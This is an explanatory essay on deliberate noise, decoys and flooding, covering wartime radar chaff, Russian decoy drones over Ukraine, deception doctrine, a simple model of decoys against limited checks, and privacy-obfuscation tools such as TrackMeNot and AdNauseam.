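# Deliberate noise: decoys and flooding as protection and as attack in the age of AI

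## How noise, decoys and flooding work

Deliberate noise is false or irrelevant information that someone adds to a channel so that an observer cannot find what is real or lacks the resources to check. Air forces use it against radar. People who do not want companies or the police to track them also use it, a practice called obfuscation, and some governments flood public discussion with it as a form of censorship. AI systems now produce large amounts of this material and also have to read it.

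In the autumn of 2024, Russia was sending armed drones towards Ukrainian cities alongside dozens of unarmed ones, some containing only rags or foam, and Ukrainian air-defence crews could not tell them apart on radar. The Associated Press's *Operation False Target* (2024) traced the plan to late 2022 and the drones to a factory in Tatarstan, which was making about 40 unarmed drones a day and about ten armed ones, which cost an estimated $50,000 each. "For us, it's just a point on the radar," said Colonel Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for the Ukrainian air force. Crews could see the point's speed, direction and altitude, but could not tell from these whether to fire a missile at it. One marksman who had brought down about a dozen drones did not learn that one of them was full of rags until it was on the ground.

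A few terms help compare that screen with other cases. The signal is the true item an observer is looking for, in this case the echo of an armed drone. The channel is any route by which information reaches the observer, such as a radar band, a hashtag or a complaints inbox. The observer is the person or machine that reads the channel and acts on it.

One way noise can act on the channel is by masking, which covers the signal with formless interference. A radio jammer does this when it transmits on a radar's own frequency until the echo disappears. But at short range the true echo grows strong enough to stand out again, and the observer can infer from the interference that somebody has something to hide. *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, from the US Army's manual on battlefield deception, describes how German signals officers got round the second problem. They jammed British radar at the same time every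 day until the operators blamed the atmosphere, and on 12 February 1942 three German warships slipped out of Brest under cover of the jamming.

A decoy is a false item made to look like the real one. Telling the two apart is called discrimination, and the foam drone works because the crew can't do this by radar. Flooding adds so many items to a channel that attention or the capacity to check them runs out, whether or not the items resemble the signal. The categories can overlap. Each unarmed drone over Kyiv is a decoy, and the drones together are also a flood, with at least 1,889 of all kinds arriving in October 2024. Radar chaff, the clouds of reflective strips that aircraft release, can act as a mask or as a crowd of decoys.

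### Hiding, exhausting, delaying

Deliberate noise can hide a target, use up the observer's resources or gain time. Hiding fails as soon as the observer learns to tell the target from the noise. Exhaustion is more reliable because it can work even when the observer knows that many of the targets are decoys. In November 2024, Ukrainian commanders knew that more than half of the incoming drones were unarmed, but they fired anyway because they could not tell which ones. The Russian newspaper Izvestia described the aim as making the enemy waste ammunition before the armed drones arrived, and the Associated Press found that missiles often followed once the drones had worn down the defences. The US Congressional Research Service also concludes from recent wars that large mixed salvos of missiles and drones can exhaust a defender's interceptors.

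By the Associated Press's count, fewer than 6% of the drones launched since the end of July 2024 hit a discernible target. That count includes unarmed drones, which could not destroy a target, so the rate for armed drones may have been twice as high or more. The hit rate also doesn't count the decoys that succeeded by drawing a defender's missile.

Noise can cause delay because an observer who cannot tell which report is true has good reason to wait for the next one. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues pointed out in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (1980) that this delay gives the deceiver time to gather forces and keep the initiative. A later army manual, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted, lists "operational paralysis" among the effects a commander can hope for.

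### Ambiguity and misdirection

Daniel and Herbig, political and military analysts at the US Naval Postgraduate School, distinguished two types of deception, and the army manual adopted their distinction. Misdirection, or M-type, deception makes the observer sure of one particular falsehood, and the US Army describes its victim as "very certain, very determined, and completely wrong." Ambiguity, or A-type, deception leaves the observer less sure what is true.

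Germany's deception before its 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union was unusually pure misdirection. The Germans could not hide the build-up on the border, so they passed it off as an exercise connected with the invasion of Britain. They also encouraged Stalin's existing belief that an ultimatum would precede any attack. Plan Bodyguard, which protected the Normandy landings of 1944, by contrast used a good deal of ambiguity. The Allies threatened Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean so that the German command could not safely withdraw troops from any of them.

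Most deliberate noise is ambiguity deception, which partly explains why it is so widely available. To misdirect a victim, a deceiver has to know what the victim already believes. In 110 of the 131 historical cases that the US Army's manual tabulates, deceivers built on the enemy's existing expectations. Making noise is much less demanding because the maker need not steer the observer towards any particular false item. The items only have to be plausible and too important for the observer to risk ignoring.

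In practice the two types overlap. Daniel and colleagues treat them as the ends of a continuum from utter confusion to convinced error, and note that failed misdirection tends to move towards confusion when the victim delays choosing. They place Fortitude South, the plan to make the Germans expect the main landing at Calais, about three-quarters of the way towards misdirection. Hitler and most of his generals did expect Calais, but they still kept troops along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg.

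It is hard to judge whether any of this worked. Daniel and colleagues propose measuring a deception by what the deceiver gained from the victim's actions, because changing the victim's beliefs gains nothing by itself. By that standard, they credit Bodyguard's many threats with helping to hold German divisions in Norway and the Balkans when they were needed in France. According to the US Army, however, Allied planners took the lack of any large troop movement out of Norway in decrypted German messages as proof of success, when Hitler was keeping the troops there because he had decided that Norway was his "zone of destiny." The same observation fits a deception that worked and one that nobody noticed, so anyone who credits noise with an effect has to rule out that the observer would have done the same thing anyway.

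### Signal and noise before Pearl Harbor

The terms signal and noise entered the study of surprise attack from communications theory, chiefly through Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a history of what American officials knew before the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941. The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, by L. B. Kirkpatrick, quotes at length her argument that the United States missed the attack "because of a plethora of irrelevant" signals, although it had never had so complete an intelligence picture of an enemy. Reports about Japan competed with a mass of reports about the war in Europe. Alerts in June, July and October of 1941 had come to nothing. The few officials who saw the decrypted Japanese messages had only a brief look, and each assumed that the others had read them the same way. The relevant signals became easy to pick out only after the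 attack, since each had been compatible with several possible futures.

Most of this noise was accidental, although Japan also ran a deception programme. The US Army's manual adds that a deceiver can create noise deliberately to bury a signal, just as accidental noise can.

How far noise explains Pearl Harbor is open to dispute. Wohlstetter herself conceded that no single person or agency ever held all the signals at once, and that none of the last-minute estimates of Japanese targets included Pearl Harbor. Erik Dahl, a retired naval intelligence officer, built a case on this sort of gap in his 2013 book *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*. According to Herman Reinhold's review of the same title in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Dahl argues that the Americans lacked precise tactical warning and that their leaders were unreceptive to the intelligence they had. He contrasts this with the Battle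 of Midway six months later, when naval intelligence supplied specific information about Japanese plans and commanders acted on it. If Dahl is right, removing the irrelevant reports would still have left the analysts without a warning, because noise can hide only a signal that is already in the channel. Wohlstetter's account is strongest on why nobody put the fragments together, and weaker on whether the fragments would have been enough.

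Repeated false alarms, like the earlier alerts of 1941, make an observer slow to react to the real thing, and the US Army's manual treats this as a technique. It cites a 1981 CIA paper in which deceivers who combined false alarms with other methods achieved surprise 92% of the time, against 67% for deception without false alarms. False alarms plausibly help, but the size of the effect is not well established. The manual also gives a rate of 100%, over 23 cases, for what sounds like the same combination, and historians are more likely to record a ruse that worked than one that the enemy ignored.

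### Guarding one site out of N

The US Army illustrates ambiguity with a small game. An attacker can strike either of two places, and the defender has the forces to guard only one. If the defender has no idea which the attacker will choose, the attacker has an even chance of finding its target undefended. If the attacker convinces the defender that a third place is also possible, that chance rises to 2/3, because the defender can still guard only one. In general, with N plausible sites and one guard, the attacker gets through with probability (N − 1)/N, which is 90% for ten sites. The probability approaches 1 as N grows, although the attacker has added nothing to the attack itself.

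Misdirection would work even better in this game, since a defender who is sure of the wrong site always leaves the right one open. But it is also more fragile, because with two sites, a defender who sees through the feint knows exactly where the attack will come. By contrast, if an attacker has ten plausible sites and the defender rules one out, the attacker's chance of success falls only from 9/10 to 8/9.

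False sites must be plausible both individually and as a set. The planners of the 1943 invasion of Sicily dropped their simulated threats to northern and western France and to the islands of Pantelleria and Lampedusa, because so many threats at once would have strained German belief. They had also noticed that Sicily was almost the only objective they were not threatening, so a careful German observer might have inferred that it was the real target. Adding false sites can therefore make the true one easier to find if the deceiver does not treat it like the rest.

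### A model of decoys and checks

In the game, the observer cannot tell the sites apart at all and can guard only one. Real observers can usually tell them apart to some extent and check more than one. A slightly larger model allows for both.

There is one real target among *N* decoys. An observer examines every item and flags those that seem real. The observer flags the target with probability *h*, the hit rate, and flags each decoy independently with probability *f*, the false-alarm rate. A decoy indistinguishable from the target has an *f* close to *h* or to 1, while a crude one has an *f* near zero. The observer then picks *k* of the flagged items at random to inspect or shoot at, where *k* is the observer's checking capacity.

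To catch the target, the observer must flag it and then pick it. Suppose it has a flag, and X of the decoys have flags as well. The list then holds 1 + X items. If that is no more than *k*, the observer checks everything and finds the target. If it is more, the target is among those picked with probability *k*/(1 + X). Since X varies from one occasion to the next, the answer needs an average over its possible values:

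chance of catching the target = *h* × average of the smaller of 1 and *k*/(1 + X)

With *h* = 0.95, twenty decoys and four checks, the result depends on *f*. If *f* = 1, every decoy is flagged, the list holds 21 items, and the chance of checking the real one is 0.95 × 4/21, or about 18%. If *f* = 0.5, about ten decoys are flagged. On average, 0.381 of the list can then be checked, so the chance is 0.95 × 0.381, or 36%. If *f* = 0.1, only two decoys are flagged on average, and the whole list can be checked about 87% of the time. The average share checked rises to 0.966, and the chance to about 92%.

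| False-alarm rate *f* | Decoys flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged target gets a check | Chance of catching the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 19% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 38% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 97% | 92% |

Every row has the same number of decoys. Only their resemblance to the target changes, and that is enough to take the observer from nearly helpless to nearly certain of a catch. Four perfect decoys would cut the chance of a catch to 76%, which protects the target better than twenty poor ones do. It would take forty poor decoys to reach the same 76%, and roughly 210 to match twenty perfect ones.

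The number of decoys still matters. When the list is nearly always longer than *k*, the chance of a catch is very close to *h* × *k*/((N + 1) × *f*), so doubling the number of decoys protects the target about as much as doubling the false-alarm rate. Resemblance can matter more for a reason the formula doesn't include. A maker has to spend resources on each added decoy, whereas an observer who finds a single telltale difference, such as a wrong speed or a repeated phrase, can lower *f* for the whole batch.

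Observers can also raise *k*. Going from four checks to eight lifts the 18% to 36%, exactly as much as halving the false-alarm rate does. They can also become stricter about what they flag, though they then miss the target more often. An observer who drops *h* from 0.95 to 0.7 and thereby brings *f* from 0.5 down to 0.1 catches the target 68% of the time instead of 36%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does. It may be for someone sorting complaints, but probably not for a crew protecting a city block from 50 kilograms of explosive.

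Masking lowers *h* in the model, and checking can't find a target that is never flagged. Flooding with obvious rubbish is harder to model because the model assumes that the initial look takes no time, which is seldom true. Someone has to open every message in an inbox to learn that it is junk, and if opening a message takes as long as checking it, every item counts as flagged and *f* is in effect 1. A flood can therefore succeed even if its items look nothing like the target.

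The air war over Ukraine in 2026 was partly a contest over *k*, the number of targets a defender can deal with in the time available. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) counted 2,500 Russian drones, including decoys, in the week of 11 to 17 May. Ukraine was by then using cheap interceptor drones on a large scale, and by May these had destroyed more than 3,500 aircraft. Russian launches fell in the months that followed. Russia then turned to jet-powered drones, about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine stopped went down. Faster aircraft reduce *k*, which has the same effect as adding decoys.

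### The dispute over deliberate noise

Defenders of noise hold that it lets a weaker party, such as a bomber crew tracked by radar or a person under surveillance, protect itself with few resources from an observer it cannot escape. Critics hold that flooding destroys shared verification, which lets many people who do not trust one another settle what happened. Others are sceptical of this harm and hold that flooding affects the public's beliefs and behaviour much less than the critics fear.

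## The case for decoys in war

The case for deliberate noise is simplest for soldiers, because the enemy watching them is trying to kill them and they cannot ask it to stop looking. Once the enemy's sensors are too good to hide from, false targets may be the cheapest protection left. British bomber crews were in that position when they flew to Hamburg in July 1943. Their losses before and after they began dropping decoys are among the clearest evidence that decoys protect the people who use them.

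### Window

By 1942 a belt of German radars covered the approaches from Britain. Long-range sets called Freya picked up bombers early, and shorter-range sets called Würzburg gave ground controllers positions accurate enough to steer a night fighter or aim a gun. The Germans had divided the sky over occupied Europe into boxes with a night fighter in each, so each box could check few targets at a time.

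In 1937 the British radar researcher Gerald Touch suggested that wires hanging from balloons or parachutes might overwhelm a radar with false echoes, and the physicist R. V. Jones had a similar idea using falling foil. Early in 1942 Joan Curran, at the government's radar laboratory, worked out a practical scheme in which aircraft would drop packets of foil-backed paper strips. The laboratory's head code-named it Window, and Americans later called it chaff.

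The strips work by resonance. A radar sends out radio waves and detects the echoes. When the waves hit a metal strip, they drive an electric current back and forth along it, which makes the strip radiate waves of its own. The current is strongest when the strip is about half a wavelength long. The Würzburg worked at roughly 560 megahertz, a wavelength of about 54 centimetres, so the British cut their strips to 27 centimetres. Engineers commonly approximate the average echo of one such strip as that of a reflecting target with an area of 0.15 times the wavelength squared, here about 0.04 square metres. A bundle of a thousand strips weighed about a pound and, once spread out, returned about as much as a target of 43 square metres, which is in the range of a heavy bomber.

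To cut the foil strips to the right length, the British had to know which frequencies German radars used. In February 1942 British paratroopers raided a Würzburg radar site on the French coast and brought parts of the set home. From these parts and later reconnaissance, the British learned that all German radars worked in no more than three frequency bands, so a few lengths of foil would work against all of them.

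The RAF then left Window unused for more than a year. Professor Lindemann, the government's leading scientific adviser, warned that the Luftwaffe would copy it at once and could begin a new Blitz, and the commands responsible for Britain's air defence blocked its use until July 1943. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, thought the secrecy foolish. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah* (2007) quotes him as saying that the biggest mistake in war was for a country to think itself "so damn clever" that it dared not show an equal enemy a weapon. He was right about the enemy's knowledge, since German scientists had meanwhile developed the same device, which they called Düppel, and German commanders had held it back for fear that the British would copy it. Japan's navy had also independently developed strips of "deceiving paper" by the middle of 1943.

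On the night of 24 July 1943, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg. Their crews dropped a bundle of Window, strips of radar-reflecting foil, every minute. Freya radars had given the city more than an hour's warning of the raid, but Window hid the position of each bomber. False returns flooded the Würzburg radar screens, and controllers lost their contacts. The fighters' onboard radars were no better, so their pilots had to look for the bombers' silhouettes against the sky. Returning bomber crews described searchlights waving about aimlessly.

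Bomber Command lost 12 aircraft that night, or 1.5%. It had lost about 6% of the force on each earlier mission to Hamburg. Over the three July raids it lost 57 aircraft in 2,355 sorties, or 2.4%. At the old rate it would have lost about 141, roughly 84 more. With seven men in a heavy bomber, those 84 aircraft would have carried nearly 600 airmen.

Weather and route also affect losses, so Window may not account for all of the difference. But the evidence for Window is much better than for the Allied threats to Norway, where the only sign of success was that the enemy stayed in place. British signals intelligence confirmed at the time that the German controllers were confused, which is direct evidence of the step linking the foil to the lower losses. The advantage began to shrink early. The British lost 45 aircraft, or 2.9%, in the second and third raids combined, and the Germans soon found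 ways to intercept bombers without the Würzburg.

Foil protects the aircrews who drop it, whatever their mission. The second raid started a firestorm that killed more than 40,000 people, most of whom died of asphyxiation in their basements or in the burning streets.

Whether the RAF should have used Window sooner is a harder question than Harris allowed. The Luftwaffe first used its own foil, Düppel, in retaliation on the night of 7 October 1943. Düppel deceived the Allied radars during the German raid on the Italian port of Bari that December. It made little difference in the attacks on London early in 1944, because the Germans had few bombers and Britain's many night fighters often found them anyway. Lindemann was right that the enemy would copy the device, but the new Blitz he feared never came. By then, however, Britain had radars of much shorter wavelength, which Fighter Command expected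 to cope with German foil and would not have had in early 1942. Bomber crews died because of the delay, and people on the ground were somewhat safer, but nobody can say exactly how large either effect was.

The US Army concludes from such cases that a deceiver may do well to keep a good device in reserve until the stakes are high. It adds that commanders often worry too much that a trick will be worthless once used, citing chaff, which air forces were still using decades after its first use. In the Falklands War of 1982, British engineers improvised a way to carry chaff on Sea Harriers, which had no chaff dispensers, by packing it into the airbrake wells with welding rods, split pins and string.

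### Teaching the enemy what to expect

Window worked best against an observer who had never seen it. A deceiver can also exploit familiarity by showing the observer something so often that it no longer means anything to them.

In February 1942, German jamming covered the escape of the warships *Scharnhorst*, *Gneisenau* and *Prinz Eugen* from Brest. General Wolfgang Martini, head of the Luftwaffe's signals service, had his operators jam at the same hour each day and increase the interference a little each time, so that no day differed much from the one before. People often miss small changes in what they are watching, even when the changes add up to a large one, and the US Army's manual tells deceivers to exploit this weakness.

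The RAF used habit in much the same way before its attack on Peenemünde, the German rocket research station on the Baltic, on 17 August 1943. For some time it had been sending Mosquitoes, fast light bombers, along one route to Berlin. Each flight sent people along the way into their shelters and brought German fighters up over the capital. On the night of the attack, eight Mosquitoes flew the usual route, and the Germans sent 203 fighters to Berlin to meet the main force they assumed was following. The main force of 597 bombers was on its way to Peenemünde, where all but 26 attacked. The RAF lost 40 bombers from the main force and one aircraft from the diversion, and another 32 bombers were damaged.

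A postwar German account cited by the US Army claims that without the ruse another 160 bombers might have been shot down, which would have brought losses to a third of the force. That figure is probably far too high, since Bomber Command lost about 12% of its force in its worst large raid of the war, on Nuremberg in March 1944. Even with the ruse, the loss rate at Peenemünde was 6.7%, slightly higher than on Hamburg raids before Window. Better evidence for the ruse is that 203 German fighters were in the wrong place during the critical hour, about 25 for each Mosquito over Berlin.

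The eight Mosquitoes were real bombers on a familiar route, but the conclusion the Germans had learned to draw from such a flight was false this time. The US Army notes that a deceiver can produce either ambiguity or misdirection by telling only the truth.

### The maxims

American officers have tried to turn cases like these into rules. A 1981 CIA research project drew on 232 engagements to produce ten maxims of deception. The US Army built its manual on them and still included them in its deception doctrine in 2019, according to *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025). Mick Ryan is a retired Australian general, and Peter Singer is a strategist at New America, an American think tank.

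The first maxim is to reinforce what the enemy already expects. The Allies could do this with Calais because they knew from decrypted messages that Hitler expected a landing there. According to Ryan and Singer, Ukraine did the same before its 2024 offensive into the Russian region of Kursk, by encouraging the existing belief that it could no longer attack on a large scale.

Another maxim is to arrange for feedback, because a deceiver who cannot see the enemy's reaction has to guess whether the deception is working. A third is that deception gets harder as the enemy gains more channels of information, unless the deceiver controls those as well. Window, for example, could not stop a pilot from spotting bombers by eye on a clear night.

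The maxims generally recommend misdirection over ambiguity, but the US Army makes an exception when the enemy already knows several parts of the truth. The planner cannot take that knowledge back, so adding plausible alternatives may be the best option left. This exception amounts to the professional case for noise. An air force attacking a country covered by radar is in that situation every night, because the defender will know that something is coming and roughly when.

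The Sicily planners worried about straining German belief, but that risk applies more to false plans than to false objects. An enemy general may doubt that an army can threaten six coasts at once, whereas 500 drones are believable from a country with large drone factories. An air-defence crew also has to deal with each point on the screen, whatever it believes about the total.

False plans also need real equipment to make them believable. In 1941 Germany staged preparations for an invasion of south-east England to cover its build-up against the Soviet Union. The false plan called for eight infantry divisions and an airborne unit, but the staff had only five landing barges and ten fishing boats because real operations kept taking priority. The British seem not to have believed the deception.

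An army can mistake a planted document for a genuine one, or the reverse. In North Africa the British printed a false map of the ground near Alam el Halfa and let the Germans capture it in an armoured car. The Germans then advanced over rough ground that the map had concealed. Early in the war, a lost German aircraft came down in Belgium carrying genuine plans for the attack on the Low Countries. The Belgians thought the plans were too good to be true and assumed they had been planted.

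It is unclear how strong this evidence is. The US Army describes some of its principles as anecdotal and "generally untested in the formal sense". The rates of surprise in the CIA study apply to the engagements in its collection, and a commander can't use them as the odds for the next operation. Skeffington's *Military Deception in Focus* examined 40 historical battles drawn at random and found deception in 30–53% of operations, whereas earlier estimates were above 80%. The study didn't directly measure how often deception works, but a collection that overstates how often commanders deceive could easily overstate how often deception works too. Ryan and Singer quote a 2003 RAND report that found the research on deception among animals richer and more rigorous than the research on deception in war.

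### Foam drones over Ukraine

The decoys that Russia sends over Ukraine work on the same principle as Window, but each one flies like an aircraft. The two main models are the Gerbera, made of foam, and the Parodiya, made of wood. They accompany the Shahed, an Iranian-designed propeller drone that flies into its target and explodes. A small foam aircraft would normally give a weak radar echo, so the makers fit a Luneburg lens, a ball of layered plastic that focuses incoming radar waves onto a reflector at its back and returns them the way they came. The decoy's echo is then close enough to a Shahed's that crews have to treat it as one (Maurin, 2026, *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*).

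Decoys made up more than half of the swarms late in 2024, and their share has fallen since. The figures below come from a Ukrainian air force statement reported in Romanenko (2025), *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*; Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. X*; monthly reviews by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation; and Anokhin (2026), *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*.

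| Month | Long-range drones launched | Share of decoys | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | not given | about 50% | Romanenko |
| October 2025 | about 5,300 | about 40% | Kyiv Dialogue |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 38–40% | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung; Anokhin |
| February 2026 | 5,059 | up to 37% | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | about 35% | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung |

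Even as the share of decoys fell, their number rose, by these figures, from roughly 1,950 in December 2025 to 2,300 in April 2026. According to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*, Russian plans for 2026 called for about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys.

Decoys are attractive because they cost much less than attack drones or the missiles used to shoot them down. Frontliner puts a Gerbera decoy at $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed attack drone at $50,000 to $70,000. Maurin says the decoys cost less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars.

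If Russia launches 60 Shahed drones at $50,000 each and 40 Gerberas, which are foam decoys, at $2,500 each, the Shaheds cost $3 million and the decoys $100,000. The decoys increase the number of targets by two-thirds and the cost of the attack by about 3%. A defender who cannot tell the two apart and fires one $500,000 missile at each drone spends $50 million, including $20 million on decoys, which is 200 times what the decoys cost Russia.

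If the defender instead uses interceptor drones at $2,500 each, the price Maurin quotes for the Ukrainian Sting, a hundred shots cost $250,000. Each interceptor costs as much as a Gerbera and a twentieth as much as a Shahed. Even if half the interceptors miss and the defender needs two for every drone, the defender spends $500,000 against a wave worth $3.1 million.

Such ratios leave out the value of what the defender is protecting. If 60 of every 100 drones are armed, it is worth firing a $500,000 missile at an unidentified drone when its target is worth more than about $830,000, since 60% of that is $500,000. Without decoys the threshold would be $500,000. A power station or a block of flats is worth far more than either figure, so crews were right to keep firing at swarms they knew were mostly foam decoys. The decoys had more effect on the stock of missiles, which takes time to replace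 even when there is money to do so. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung reported that Ukraine stopped only 17% of ballistic missiles in April 2026, down from an average of 37% in the first quarter. Decoy drones did not cause this drop, which the foundation linked to shortages of interceptors, including Patriot missiles that had been used up at a high rate in the Iran conflict. But it gives an idea of how much protection a defender loses when interceptors run out.

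### Ukraine's answer, and Russia's

By the end of last winter, interceptor drones accounted for 30% of the Russian drones that Ukraine destroyed (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). Ukraine has also made interception cheaper in other ways, such as new tactics for fighter jets and weapons for other kinds of aircraft, according to a report from the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, summarised by Breaking Defense (2026). The institute also found that Russian strikes still opened with many hundreds of attack drones and decoys to saturate the defences. Ukraine has built its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to wear down Russian air defences.

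Russia responded to the interceptors mainly with faster drones, powered by jets and capable of up to 600 kilometres an hour. The Ukrainian air force counted more than 4,000 of them launched in October 2026, along with 4,740 propeller drones. In the week of 22 to 28 November, jets made up almost 60% of more than 1,900 launches, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026), a digest of Ukrainian military figures. Ukraine shot down 77% of the jets and stopped 91% of everything else, decoys included. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, calculated that 255 jets got past the defences, compared with roughly 70 slower drones. By 6 December Ukraine was shooting down 80% of the jets. Its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, still called the remaining fifth a "bloody awful situation", as reported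 by Fenbert (2026) in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*.

On these figures, most of what now gets through does so because it is fast. That doesn't mean the decoys have failed, because the 91% does not separate Shaheds from Gerberas, and a Gerbera serves its purpose when it draws an interceptor. A crew intercepting a foam decoy also isn't chasing a jet. But the price of stopping decoys has changed. When the defender's shot costs as much as the decoy, the decoy no longer ruins the defender financially, and its remaining value is the time and attention it takes up.

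Russia has also begun to arm its decoys. In November 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described an enlarged model, the Gerbera-2, with a 25-kilogram warhead, a range of 1,200 kilometres and a rear-facing camera for spotting interceptors. Rushton (2026), in *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*, adds that one had turned up with its warhead on Poland's Baltic coast in September. Even a few armed Gerberas may make the unarmed ones more effective, because a defender who recognises a Gerbera can no longer assume it is harmless and let it pass.

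### A radio call at Pokrovsk

Decoys can also be used to get information about the enemy. On the night of 5 January 2025, Édouard Maurin was in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, in the east of the country. His unit was due to occupy a trench the next day but did not know whether Ukrainians or Russians held it. The unit knew that the Russians were listening to its radio, so Maurin radioed for help, pretending to be inside the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker with a third, unarmed figure, apparently a prisoner, and starting to search the position.

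The Ukrainians had learned from the call who held the trench, that the enemy was acting on their radio traffic, and that there was probably a captive. In the fighting that followed, Maurin writes, his side pretended to hold stretches of ground while it evacuated survivors from elsewhere. Other Ukrainian troops had tried something similar near Lyptsi in December 2024. Drones dropped loudspeakers behind the Russian lines to play recordings of Ukrainian voices, and robotic vehicles then attacked from a direction the Russians didn't expect and took a section of trench.

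Maurin later founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, so he has an interest in the subject. The story of the call is also one participant's account of one night. Still, it meets the maxim about feedback better than most of the famous cases, because the deceivers watched the reaction on camera within minutes. It is also hard to think of another reason why the soldiers would have come out to search just then. Maurin saw a fake call work on people, but he presents the idea that decoys can mislead automated targeting systems only as a proposal he has yet to see tested in battle.

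### Ruses and perfidy

Soldiers have long accepted deceiving each other within limits, and the law of war permits ruses but restricts perfidy. The Hague Regulations of 1907 already allowed ruses. The fullest statement is Article 37 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to which both Russia and Ukraine are parties. It defines ruses as acts that mislead an adversary or induce him to act recklessly but break no rule of the law of war, and it lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples.

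The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an adversary to believe that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, with the intent to betray that belief. The standard cases are pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian in order to get close enough to shoot. Another is posing as a member of the United Nations or of a neutral state by wearing its emblems.

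Foil and foam drones are plainly ruses, since they imitate weapons, which nobody has a duty to spare. Maurin's call seems to be a ruse too. He posed as a Ukrainian soldier asking his own side for help, which gave the Russians no duty to spare anyone. If he had offered to surrender so that his comrades could fire on whoever came to accept, he would have committed perfidy, which is illegal. Whether the attack that a decoy accompanies is lawful depends on what the attackers aim at and the harm they do to civilians, whether or not they use decoys.

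The rule protects soldiers who really are surrendering. A white flag saves lives only if the enemy believes it, and each fake one makes surrendering more dangerous.

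## The case for noise against surveillance and intruders

Soldiers may deceive each other because they are at war, but people who use a search engine aren't at war with the company that runs it, and they usually want its service. In their 2015 book *Obfuscation*, the historian of technology Finn Brunton and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that people may still feed such a company false data if they can neither refuse nor inspect its data collection.

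Search engines keep records of what people ask, and advertising networks follow them from site to site. These companies know a good deal about their users, who know very little about them. Opting out can mean giving up search, or even the web, and encryption can't hide a query from the search engine that has to answer it. But people control what they send, so they can mix in misleading data to make the record less useful. Brunton and Nissenbaum call this a "weapon of the weak", a phrase the political scientist James C. Scott had used for the ways Malaysian peasants resisted the powerful without open revolt. They don't offer it as a substitute for privacy law, as the law professors Richards and Hartzog acknowledge in their otherwise critical review, *Privacy's Trust Gap*.

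Obfuscation of this sort doesn't have to work for long. In Nautilus' *How to Obfuscate*, an excerpt from the book, Brunton and Nissenbaum point out that radar chaff only had to confuse the operator until the aircraft was out of range. They also describe Frank Ahearn, a consultant who helps people disappear, including clients fleeing stalkers or abusive spouses. Ahearn recommends inventing a few dozen people with the client's name and laying false trails, such as a credit check for a flat the client never rents. He wants the pursuer to spend their budget following up these leads.

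### TrackMeNot

Nissenbaum had already applied this principle in TrackMeNot, a browser extension she released in 2006 with Daniel Howe and Vincent Toubiana. It hides a user's searches among invented ones. The US Department of Justice had recently asked Google for its search logs, and a reporter had identified some people from logs that AOL had published without names.

TrackMeNot starts with a list of terms from news feeds. It turns them into queries and sends these to the search engine in a pattern meant to resemble a person's searching. It then adds new terms from the results to the list, so different users end up with different lists. Someone who wanted a café with wifi in Chelsea might also appear to have looked for kennels in Savannah, fresh juice in Miami and a telescoping halogen light. The real search goes through unchanged, because the user wants its results.

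Suppose the extension sends nine invented searches for each real one, and the search engine can't tell them apart. Any one search in the log then has a 10% chance of being real, so the user can plausibly deny having made it. Repeated searches on one topic are harder to deny. If someone looks up the same illness on twenty days, while the invented searches are scattered over thousands of topics, the illness will still stand out.

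The security expert Bruce Schneier raised this kind of weakness in *Obfuscation as a Privacy Tool* (2019). He doubted that random noise does much to hide a signal, but allowed that it "might be enough" against companies that watch people for profit. That is reasonable, since a company with millions of other users has little reason to put much effort into cleaning up one person's record. Noise offers less protection if the cleaning takes little effort, and researchers have trained software to pick out the fake searches that TrackMeNot generates.

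### AdNauseam

Howe, Nissenbaum and the designer Mushon Zer-Aviv later applied obfuscation to advertising. Their browser extension AdNauseam, first released in 2014, hides advertisements from the user and clicks on them in the background. Howe and Nissenbaum explain how it works in *Engineering Privacy and Protest*.

When a page loads, AdNauseam checks the page's requests to other servers against public lists of advertisers and trackers, using code from the ad blocker uBlock Origin. It blocks invisible trackers but lets the advertisements download, hides them, and stores a copy of each in a "vault" where the user can see what advertisers have shown them. It then sends the request that the browser would have sent if the user had clicked. To guard against malicious software, it doesn't run any code in the response. Some networks therefore don't count these clicks, because they count a click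 only after the browser has run their code.

AdNauseam has a slider that sets the probability, from 0 to 100%, that it will click on any given advertisement. Choosing a setting is difficult because people click on so few advertisements. Suppose a user sees 1,000 and clicks on one. At 10%, AdNauseam adds about a hundred false clicks. These hide the real click well, but hardly anybody clicks that often, so the advertising network may recognise the extension and discard all the user's clicks. At 0.1%, it adds about one false click. The total then looks normal, but each click has roughly an even chance of being real.

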